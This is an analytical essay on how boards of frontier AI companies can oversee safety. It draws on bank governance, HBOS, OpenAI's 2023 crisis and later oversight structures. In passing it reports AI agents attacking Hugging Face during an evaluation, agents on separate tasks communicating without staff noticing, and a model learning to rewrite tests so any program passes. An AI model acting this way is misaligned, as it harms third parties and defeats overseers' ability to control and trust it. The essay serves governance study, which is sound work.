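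The strongest objection to the case for literacy is that a few hours of training may teach directors the vocabulary without the judgment, which could leave a board worse off. A director who has never heard of red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses) might ask for a plain explanation and keep asking until it made sense. After a short course, the same director might ask whether the company does red-teaming, hear that it does, and move on without learning anything about the quality of the work.

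Much of the available training is short. Corporate Board Member's *AI Governance*, for example, offers a workshop on a single AI scenario and promises participants a framework they can apply at their next board meeting. Directors also have little time to build on this training. In a 2024 survey cited by Heidrick & Struggles, chief executives and directors reported spending only 9% of their time on technology.

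Supporters can reply that directors already manage something similar with company finances. Kenny and Denzel write that every director should have technology proficiency relevant to the company, just as every director should be able to read a balance sheet. Few directors could prepare the accounts, but most can see that debt has risen and ask why, and can understand the audit committee when it reports a problem.

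The comparison with financial literacy has a weakness. Financial literacy works because companies prepare accounts to common standards and outside auditors check them, but frontier AI companies still have no common testing method. A director who learned to read last year's safety report might find that this year's uses different tests, with no easy way to tell whether the change made the evidence better or worse.

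Better training would rely more on practice than on coursework. Westpac, an Australian bank, runs a series of sessions for its board and executives that started with culture, then covered responsible AI and then the technology, according to AICD. Sandlin and colleagues describe a company where independent experts took directors through a simulated lawsuit over AI discrimination, which revealed gaps in the board's processes. A frontier AI company could give directors the evidence from a past release, ideally one where a weakness came to light later, and have them work out what they should have asked at the time.

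Who teaches directors also matters. Directors who learn alongside executives, as at Westpac, gain a shared vocabulary with them but may also pick up management's assumptions about which risks are serious. At a frontier AI company, the staff know the material best and have the most to gain from a board that shares their views. Outside teachers would reduce this problem, and the board could choose them without management's help.

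AICD and NACD draw their advice from the experience of directors and experts. That is a reasonable basis for a course, but it doesn't show that trained directors catch more weak claims. Boiciuc calls fluency "perishable", so directors would have to keep practicing. The case for training every director is strongest for boards that already have a specialist, because trained colleagues can understand the specialist's warning and act on it. On a board without one, trained directors might ask the right question but still have to rely on management to judge whether the answer was good enough.

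## The case for generalist directors who question well and rely on experts

Supporters of generalists accept that most directors will never be able to judge an AI evaluation for themselves. They think a board can still do its job if its members are experienced and independent, test management's proposals, and call in experts when they need them. They see challenge as mainly a matter of how directors behave, so they think a board of AI researchers is little better than a board of accountants if neither ever contradicts the chief executive.

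This view owes a lot to British banking. In February 2009, after the government had rescued several banks, the prime minister asked Sir David Walker, a veteran banker, to review how bank boards worked. He published his conclusions that November in *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (Walker, 2009).

### Why bank directors didn't challenge

Some British banks had come through the crisis far better than others, despite working under the same rules and in the same markets. Walker thought only differences in how the banks were run could fully explain this. He concluded that the boards' main failings "related much more to patterns of behaviour than to organisation".

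He expected a board to handle a major decision in a fixed order, in which executives present a proposal, directors challenge it in a disciplined way, and the whole board decides. All the directors, including any who had doubts, then give the executives full authority to carry out the decision. On many boards, the challenge step seemed to have been dropped.

If management at a frontier AI company proposed releasing a model, directors would test the evidence on its capabilities and safeguards before the board voted. After the vote, a director who had lost the argument wouldn't keep reopening it. But Walker also wanted boards to look again at existing business when conditions changed, which for an AI developer would include someone finding a new way around a released model's safeguards.

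Walker gave several reasons why directors keep quiet. Some lack the confidence to probe a complex subject, where even thinking of a suitable question is hard. Others worry that colleagues will see a challenge as disloyal, and the board then treats their silence as agreement. A chief executive with a long record of success is especially hard to question, although Walker thought this was when questions mattered most.

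Most of his remedies make it easier to speak up:

- Each non-executive gets a personal program of induction and training, which the chair reviews with them every year, and dedicated staff support when they need advice.
- Several non-executives at a major bank commit at least 30 to 36 days a year, compared with about 25 before the crisis.
- The chair leaves enough time for substantive discussion, encourages dissent and makes sure directors get accurate information.
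- Non-executives have more opportunity to talk without executives in the room.

Some respondents objected that the time requirement would exclude overseas directors and serving chief executives, so Walker applied it only to some of the board. The requirement is also modest, since a director of a frontier AI company who gave 36 days a year would have three days a month for all board work, including finance and strategy.

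Under the code for listed British companies, non-executives were already expected to "constructively challenge" proposals on strategy, and Walker wanted to strengthen that wording for banks. They are still expected to challenge constructively under the UK Corporate Governance Code, which replaced the earlier code in 2010. Walker left the body responsible for the code to decide how far his ideas should apply outside finance. The Institute of Directors, in *The Walker Review of corporate governance* (2022), thought several recommendations on risk and pay would be irrelevant or undesirable for companies outside finance.

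### How far Walker supports generalists

Walker expected most of a bank's non-executives to have relevant financial experience rather than be generalists. He thought banks needed relevant experience on their boards more than drug, defense or energy companies did, because a bank's failure can harm the whole of society and its risks can change very quickly. Both reasons apply to a company that trains frontier models.

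Walker did think generalists had an important part to play. Directors from the industry might agree too readily with executives who share their background, and directors from elsewhere can challenge that agreement. Generalists may also be better at judging whether the executive team is any good, which Walker considered the most important thing for non-executives to be sure of. He noted that several failed banks had plenty of financial experience on their boards, and that this may have falsely reassured the other directors.

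The evidence for this case is weaker than its influence suggests. Walker's advisers told him that research on how non-executives affect company performance gave little guidance. He relied mostly on the experience of the people he consulted and on comparisons between banks, so his review is better at describing how challenge fails than at proving what would restore it.

An annex on the psychology of boards, by the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations and the firm Crelos, has similar limits. It recommends boards of 8 to 12 people and committees of 5 to 9, but bases these figures on research into groups in general. It also argues that behavior can be learned, and that leadership behavior predicts success in complex roles better than industry experience does.

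The paper's most useful part for an AI company describes how a board may respond to a subject that makes it uncomfortable. Directors tell themselves that every field has its specialists and leave the subject to a committee. They then start to suspect the specialists of misleading them, and may reject the committee's findings because they dislike the subject. The paper explains this with ideas from psychoanalysis and doesn't test it on real boards. Still, it is easy to imagine this happening when a safety committee recommends delaying a profitable release and the other directors have never discussed the evidence with the committee.

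### What missing challenge looked like at HBOS

HBOS was a British bank formed in 2001 when Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged. It lent heavily on commercial property and depended on money markets for funding. On 1 October 2008, nearly unable to pay its debts, it asked the Bank of England for emergency funding. Over the next few years it recorded £52.6 billion of losses on loans and investments. The official account is *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FCA and PRA, Britain's two main financial regulators.

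The non-executives at HBOS were typical generalist directors, who had all succeeded in their own fields and had long experience of company boards. Only one of the twelve had a background in banking, and he joined in May 2007, months before the crisis. The regulators concluded that this lack of banking knowledge made it harder for the board to challenge executives.

In records from the time, the regulators found no debate among directors about the bank's largest risks, including its dependence on money markets and its Corporate Division's claim to unique expertise in commercial property. The division also exceeded its lending targets in 2006 and 2007, and the regulators found no sign that the board had challenged the risks this involved.

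A generalist who had never worked in banking could have asked who outside the division had checked its claim to special expertise, or why lending kept running above target. But a director without banking experience might have taken the extra lending as good news, while someone who had lived through a property crash would have seen a warning. Similarly, if a frontier AI company's model scores far above expectations on a coding test, directors might see a commercial success and miss that the score may also be a reason to rerun the cybersecurity evaluations.

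Directors told the regulators that they had raised many points one to one, outside board meetings. The regulators replied that this could not replace a process in which non-executives challenge management as a group. A director may get an answer in a private conversation, but the other directors don't hear it, and nobody can check later whether management did what it promised.

Both chief executives of the period had limited banking experience, and only the heads of the Corporate and International divisions knew corporate lending. The board therefore had little choice but to rely on these two men to oversee their own divisions, which accounted for £37.4 billion of the £52.6 billion in losses.

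According to the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2015), HBOS's annual reports stated that the board had evaluated its own performance, but the reviewers saw no evidence of this for 2005, 2006 or 2007. Advance HE, a British charity that advises universities on governance, pointed to HBOS's poor induction of new directors and its lack of any system for keeping them up to date.

Several former non-executives, including the chairman, Lord Stevenson, rejected some of these conclusions. According to City AM's *Former HBOS non-executive directors including then-chairman Lord Stevenson and Sir Charles Dunstone*, they said the regulators had played down the "unforeseen and unforeseeable" effect of the crisis. They have a point about hindsight, and minutes can leave out a good argument. The regulators also called the board's composition typical of a large UK bank, so composition alone can't explain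 why HBOS did worse than others. But the directors had time to discuss the bank's dependence on money markets, which the board recognized as a weakness.

The regulators concluded, as barristers at Littleton Chambers quoted them, that a bank's board needs non-executives from inside and outside the industry who have both the "capacity and motivation" to challenge executives. Both seem to have been scarce at HBOS, so it is hard to say how much either would have helped alone.

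### Relying on experts under Delaware law

Gesser, Juergens and Regner, of the American law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, make a more recent case for generalists in *Board Oversight of AI*, an April 2026 memorandum. They think very few companies depend on AI heavily enough to need an AI expert on the board. They share the usual worries that candidates are scarce, that an expert may have conflicts of interest, and that other directors may defer to the expert. The lawyers want every director to have basic AI literacy, and they don't discourage appointing an expert who would also make a good director.

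Directors without that expertise can rely on other people's. Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate law, which covers many large American companies, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on information, opinions or reports from the company's officers, employees and outside experts. To be protected, directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within the person's competence, and the experts must have been chosen with reasonable care.

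Suppose a director votes to release a model after reading a report from the head of safety, and the tests later prove too weak. If the director had no reason to doubt the report, section 141(e) offers a defense against a claim of carelessness. If the director had seen warnings that the testers ran out of time, it would be harder to argue that the director relied on the report in good faith. The law therefore gives directors some reason to heed warnings but much less reason to look for them.

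The law also determines only whether directors are liable, and their good-faith reliance on the right people doesn't make a dangerous model any safer.

The memorandum is mainly useful to companies that use AI, but a frontier AI developer is one of the few for which AI is fundamental. A supermarket's chief technology officer can report on a supplier's chatbot with some detachment, whereas the officers who vouch for a frontier model's safety also oversaw its training and testing, and they answer for the launch date. Relying on them may satisfy Delaware law, but it puts the board in much the same position as the board of HBOS.

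Executives also decide how to organize the staff who produce the evidence. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says that OpenAI denied the report and said it still had research leaders for each category of risk. Whichever account is right, directors who rely on such a team need a way to learn about changes to it other than through the press.

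Walker dealt with this problem at banks by protecting the chief risk officer. He wanted the officer to be independent of the business units and to have direct access to the chair of the board's risk committee. Executives could not remove the officer without the board's agreement, and a senior non-executive would approve the officer's pay. The board of a frontier AI company could protect its head of safety testing in the same way, and directors would not need technical knowledge to vote for this.

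### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The other way to reduce dependence on management is to bring in outside experts. Walker thought regular outside advice would rarely be more dependable than good internal support and might cause needless friction with executives, although he made an exception for the risk committee. His reasoning suits a bank whose internal support staff have no stake in the loans, but it is weaker at an AI company, where nearly everyone who understands the models also works on them.

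OpenAI already used outside testers. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of the company's models that confirm its safety claims or add evidence for them. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI went further and announced that staff from four AI safety and research organizations would become "embedded assessors", who would see some internal models and training processes, talk to some employees, and publish findings after OpenAI had removed confidential information.

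Critics compared this with what Sam Altman had promised in September, when he said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". An NPR story, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reported several limits:

- Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said each assessor had a very narrow scope, and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees.
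- None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages.
- Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if employees whom OpenAI had not approved in advance contacted its assessors, the assessors would have to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

The last limit matters a great deal to a board. If an employee without that approval took doubts about a test to an assessor, the assessor would have to involve OpenAI before discussing them in any depth. That could deter employees who are already afraid to speak, as the dismissed researchers said their former colleagues were. One of those researchers, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the plan would work only if auditors had the same access as employees and were not simply hired to do a specific job. He is in dispute with OpenAI, but his objection doesn't depend on his account of the dismissals.

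OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting company statements on things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These statements do not contradict the critics' claims about Slack or the approved list. Still, outsiders rarely get this close to a company's unreleased products, and later assessments may improve on this first attempt.

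Directors could learn more from the assessors than the public does. They could ask to approve the choice of organizations, read the findings before anyone removes material, and meet the assessors without executives present. A generalist could open that meeting by asking what the assessors had requested but not received. This question is hard to evade and could reveal more than a long discussion of the results. To judge whether the missing access mattered, the director would need the assessors' opinion or a colleague who knows the field.

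### Internal audit

Embedded assessors look at particular safety questions. Internal audit would give the board its own permanent source of information inside the company. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines the term in its narrow corporate governance sense, as a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee.

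Schuett uses the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk, to explain where internal audit fits. The people who make and sell the product are responsible for its risks, and specialist risk staff support, monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors take no part in this work, so they can check it without judging their own decisions. Outside auditors and regulators are more independent still. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would roughly fit the role of specialist risk staff, because it recommends what to do about each model.

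Internal auditors could review a past release without repeating the evaluations, by following the evidence from the first tests to the board's papers. They could check whether testers got the time they asked for, whether odd results reached the Capabilities Report, and whether staff had made the improvements they promised after the previous release. Most generalist directors know how to use audit reports like these, because audit committees have handled similar financial ones for decades.

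Schuett also thinks that internal audit could give directors a more accurate picture of the current level of risk, and that whistleblowers could bring their concerns to it. An employee wary of talking to an outside assessor could then go to internal audit instead, provided the auditors were independent.

Regulators found some evidence that HBOS's internal audit team raised the ratings in its reports because the business had promised to fix the problems. Schuett lists capture by senior management and added friction among the main limits of internal audit. He cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial performance, but they show associations at ordinary companies. He found no earlier study of internal audit's benefits and limits at frontier AI developers.

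The internal team that each signatory promised to form under the White House Accord could do this work. Directors could ask who appoints and who can dismiss the head of that team, and whether anyone in management edits its reports before the board sees them.

They should also ask what expertise the auditors have. Schuett notes that the benefits depend on individuals being able to spot ineffective practices, and at an AI company the people best able to do this are researchers whom other labs and outside evaluators also want to hire. An auditor who knows less than these researchers could confirm that staff followed the testing procedure without noticing that the procedure was too weak.

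## The case that access and power matter more than skill: OpenAI in November 2023

Internal auditors and outside assessors help a board only if their reports reach the directors intact and the directors can act on them. The fourth view holds that this access and power matter more than what directors know. If executives falsely tell a director that a safety review took place, they mislead her whether she is a professor of machine learning or a retired banker. If staff and investors force the board to reverse a correct decision, the directors' expertise hasn't changed the outcome.

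The main evidence for this view comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board.

### Four days in November

In November 2023 a single nonprofit board governed all of OpenAI, including its commercial business. Three of its six members worked at the company: Altman; president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board had more technical knowledge than most boards, but the three employees had nearly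 all of it.

On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman had met the board by video at noon that day, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over temporarily. Brockman was supposed to stay on as president but quit within hours. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

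Hundreds of employees then threatened to leave unless Altman returned. A podcast host who interviewed him in November 2026 put the number at 700, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). Sutskever changed sides and signed the employees' letter. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff, and the staff had somewhere else to go. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, signed the staff letter supporting him. She said in court that she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms. Toner has said employees heard that either Altman would return with a new board or the company would be destroyed. Altman said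 on a podcast that the support came from having gathered people who believed in the same mission. Both explanations could be true of different employees, so the letter is weak evidence of whether the directors were right.

### Did the directors lack experience?

One common explanation is that the directors lacked the skill to handle the situation. D'Angelo and McCauley had run technology companies, but none of the four had led a large corporation through a conflict with its chief executive. Critics think the way they handled the announcement made this obvious. The commentary *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* points out that the directors had talked for weeks without a leak, so they had time to consult lawyers, draft clear statements and ask the executives who had complained to go on the record. They did none of this well enough to withstand the reaction.

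Later findings support much of this criticism. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the crisis for OpenAI's new board, concluded that the directors had rushed, had not warned important stakeholders, and had dismissed Altman without holding a full inquiry or letting him answer their concerns. They also hadn't expected the dismissal to destabilize the company.

The directors had some reason for secrecy. Altman had reportedly been trying to get Toner off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic. The Decoder describes one-on-one meetings in which he allegedly played directors' statements off against each other. The pseudonymous writer Gwern explained why one seat mattered in a comment that Willison (2023) quoted at the time. Without Toner, Altman would have had a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint one friendly director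 after another until the board could no longer check him.

If that account is right, advance notice to Altman could have stopped the directors from removing him. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why they had prepared so little for the hours after the firing, when they had nothing left to keep secret. Experienced corporate directors would probably have arranged their own lawyers, a written case and an interim chief executive who was sure to stay. So the crisis partly shows that skill matters, though the skill was in handling corporate conflict, not in reading evaluations.

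Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her during the crisis with what she considered an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Directors who depend on the company's lawyers can be left without legal advice when their interests diverge from management's.

OpenAI's new leaders seem to have concluded that the board needed more corporate experience. When Altman returned, OpenAI promised directors with experience ranging from technology to safety to policy. The three it added in March 2024 had led the Gates Foundation, Sony's legal department and the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Campbell testified that the replacements lacked the safety experience of the directors who had left. The new board's first safety researcher, Zico Kolter, joined nine months after the crisis.

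### What the directors say they didn't know

Toner's answer to the critics is that the board could not do its job because Altman kept it from knowing what was going on. She gave her fullest account in a May 2024 podcast, saying that Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

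Former director Helen Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman didn't tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, and that he repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Altman has said that he didn't benefit from the fund. The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, since OpenAI released it as a research preview and few people there expected much of it. Still, the board couldn't have reviewed the safety of a launch it didn't know about.

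McCauley gave a similar account under oath. Her recorded testimony was played in May 2026 at the trial of the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, a California news site, she described complaints from senior leaders, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

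Some of the evidence came from inside the company. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever testified he had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year before the dismissal. In the fall of 2023 he used disappearing messages to send other directors roughly seventy pages of internal messages, personnel documents and commentary. The memos alleged deception about internal safety protocols, and one list began with "Lying", according to a summary of Farrow and Marantz (2026) in *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*. The independent directors didn't work at OpenAI, so they could not have compiled such a file themselves, however much they knew about AI.

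### The GPT-4 approvals

The clearest example of a director checking a safety claim involves GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models and features before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025).

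To find this out, Toner only needed to know that the group kept records and that she could ask for them, which any audit committee member would have known. She didn't need to understand the three features. This is the ideal case for people who put access first, because a document settled in minutes what technical questioning of Altman could not have.

At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety group's approval. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of later reporting, Altman did not tell the directors about that either. Toner could ask for the paperwork on the three enhancements because Altman had mentioned them, but she had never heard of the India test. Unless someone else tells the board what is happening, directors can ask only about the subjects that management raises.

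Campbell said at the trial that she didn't think the model in the India test posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents and follow its safety processes reliably as the technology became more powerful (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). That is a sensible standard for a board too, because directors who excuse a skipped review when the model turns out to be harmless have no good way to object the next time one is skipped.

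Murati's testimony suggests that this problem was not limited to directors. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not have to go through the Deployment Safety Board. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* reports that she answered "No" when asked whether he was telling the truth. If the chief technology officer could not rely on what she heard about a safety review, a part-time director had little chance of getting reliable information.

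There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The details of the 2022 episode come from secondhand summaries of press reports, and most of the testimony came out in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company. Wrong information can also be an honest mistake, since a busy executive can confuse what a committee approved with what it discussed. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so". Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he hadn't (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026)). But whether Altman was dishonest or careless, the directors could not rely on his account of a safety review.

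### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI has mostly answered the former directors by pointing to the WilmerHale review. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

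Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, said the review found that the old board had acted in good faith, the Daily Journal reported. But when Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies shouldn't govern themselves, Taylor and fellow director Larry Summers cited the review against them, replying that it had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman (Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*).

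The two accounts conflict less than this exchange suggests. Toner's main complaint was also about trust, and Silicon UK quotes her as saying that all four directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because he misinformed them about safety reviews, even if they don't believe any particular product is dangerous. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement, which complained about candor, had accurately given its reasons. The summary doesn't settle whether the complaint was justified or mention the GPT-4 approvals. It came from a committee of the new board, which had good reason to want the matter closed.

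In a podcast interview in November 2026, Toner said that she would "of course" vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful (Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026)). She added that if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, we are in a bad position. She therefore argues for different structures and for involving more people with more points of view.

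### The Safety and Security Committee's legal powers

OpenAI has since changed its structure, partly because two state attorneys general insisted on conditions. In October 2025 it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

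The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out what the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can do:

- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On these matters, the committee and the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
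- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever safety information that board receives.

These powers would have suited the directors of 2023 better than the ones they had. Their strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive, and using it put the whole company at risk. Delaying one model is a much smaller step and is unlikely to make hundreds of employees resign. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. The *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript. About six months earlier, he had declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a model (O'Brien,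 *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025). The public still doesn't know which models he meant or what worried the committee.

The chair's right to information is weak because it covers only what the company's board sees. If management tells that board nothing, the chair is entitled to nothing. Management told the whole board nothing when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India. Another clause offers a way around this by requiring the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this clause to ask for staff of its own or for direct access to test records.

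There is no public sign that it has done so. Not For Private Gain found no evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members all work part-time. Its critics worry most about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI employees linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an internal evaluation, but advised that stopping it was not required. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. The attack happened during testing, so the power to halt releases would have come too late, and the committee would have had to rely on its broader approval right. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines that right.

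The committee is also not fully independent of the company. Nearly all the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board too, and Ellen Aprill, a law professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), said that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware's version of the remedy, described in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), requires that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. Christiano, who is only an observer on that board, appears to be the second.

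### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides power differently. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which include electing the other three directors. These arrangements became more important on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading publicly.

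The trust prevents outside shareholders from taking over the board, even if they want the company to release models faster. But the trustees have no power comparable to the SSC's. A trustee who thought a model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which might take too long if the launch was close. The directors' authority over a release is also unclear. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board.

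Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent of the people they are supposed to check. Anthropic also uses a Nasdaq exemption for companies controlled by a single holder, in this case the trust. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the exemption allows Anthropic to have its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles nominations and governance, work that most listed companies leave to independent directors.

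Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, which it lacked when Stelling and colleagues scored its framework. If that committee clashed with the founders, the trust could in principle back it by replacing other directors. OpenAI's experience suggests that the outcome would also depend on which side the employees took, which the terms in a prospectus can't control.

### Knowing when to use the power

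A board that had everything the 2023 directors lacked, including honest reports, full access and a veto that staff would respect, would still have to decide when to use the veto. OpenAI's committee can halt a model even if it falls below the company's risk thresholds, but in that case management's evidence will all point towards release. Members would need their own reason to think the tests missed something, and people who can't judge the tests are unlikely to have one.

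An outside tester of GPT-4 wrote in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the safety testing before its release had only about 30 participants, and that only half of them were engaged. A director who asked for documents would have learned, correctly, that outsiders had tested the model. But the director would have needed some idea of what serious testing looks like to realize that the effort was too thin.

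The Hugging Face incident is a stronger example of why access may not be enough. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff noticed as early as May 2026 that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but didn't understand its significance. Directors with complete access to the same records might have seen nothing alarming in them. The staff who missed the warning were experts, so expertise wouldn't have guaranteed that a director would catch it, but a director without expertise would have been even less likely to.

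David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said he didn't need to know about AI to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities, after Microsoft's lawyer attacked him for knowing nothing about it. He also said that, if Musk's lawyers had their facts right, a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. He is right about that kind of failure, which any director can recognize once the facts are available. The same isn't true of a review that took place and was reported honestly but was too weak to find the danger.

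OpenAI's directors in 2023 seem to have wanted both skill and power. According to TBPN Digest, Toner and McCauley were frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky the GPT models were, and the board spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to add, while Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates. This account is secondhand, but if it is accurate, the board lacked technical expertise partly because it didn't have the power to appoint an expert.

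## Testing claims about what a model can do: machine-learning literacy

Even when management reports everything honestly, directors have to work out what the report means. They are likely to hear that the next training run is routine, that the new model is only a modest step, and that AI isn't yet speeding up the company's own research much. Such claims can be accurate and still mislead, and directors need some knowledge of machine learning to see how.

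### "This training run is routine"

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word in an enormous amount of text while software adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and some ability to reason. Staff don't choose these abilities one by one, so a larger training run can produce skills they weren't aiming for.

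Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score, called a reward, might come from a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests. The model could learn to repair the program, but it could also learn to rewrite the tests so that any program passes. Both get the same reward, so training would reinforce either one. Problems like this are why Christiano objects to training agents to get as much reward as they can.

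Compute is the amount of calculation in a training run, which depends on how many chips the company uses, how fast they are and how long they run. As developers improve their methods, the same compute produces a better model, so management could be wrong to call a run routine because it needs about as much compute as the last one. If a company doubled its compute and made its methods three times as efficient, the result would be like using six times the compute with the old methods.

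Recent evidence suggests that training compute alone is a poor guide to how fast models are improving. The nonprofit evaluator METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, so a director who had checked only the size of each training run would have missed the change.

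If management calls a training run routine, directors could ask what has changed since the last run in the data, the rewards, the compute and the tools the model can use. A run of familiar size might reward the model for a new kind of task or connect it to computer systems that earlier models had no access to. Directors could also ask what scores staff expect and what result would make them stop. If staff write their predictions down beforehand, the board can compare them with the outcome, and a large miss in either direction would show that staff understood the run less well than "routine" implies. Anthropic's staff already make forecasts for future models, since METR listed such forecasts among the material it couldn't publish.

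Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The attack happened during an evaluation, so the pause suggests that OpenAI no longer thought it was safe to continue training as usual.

### "The new model is a modest step"

Whether a new model is a modest step depends on which model it is compared with. In May 2026 Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. It said much the same of Claude Sonnet 5 in June. In September it reported that Claude Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological tests.

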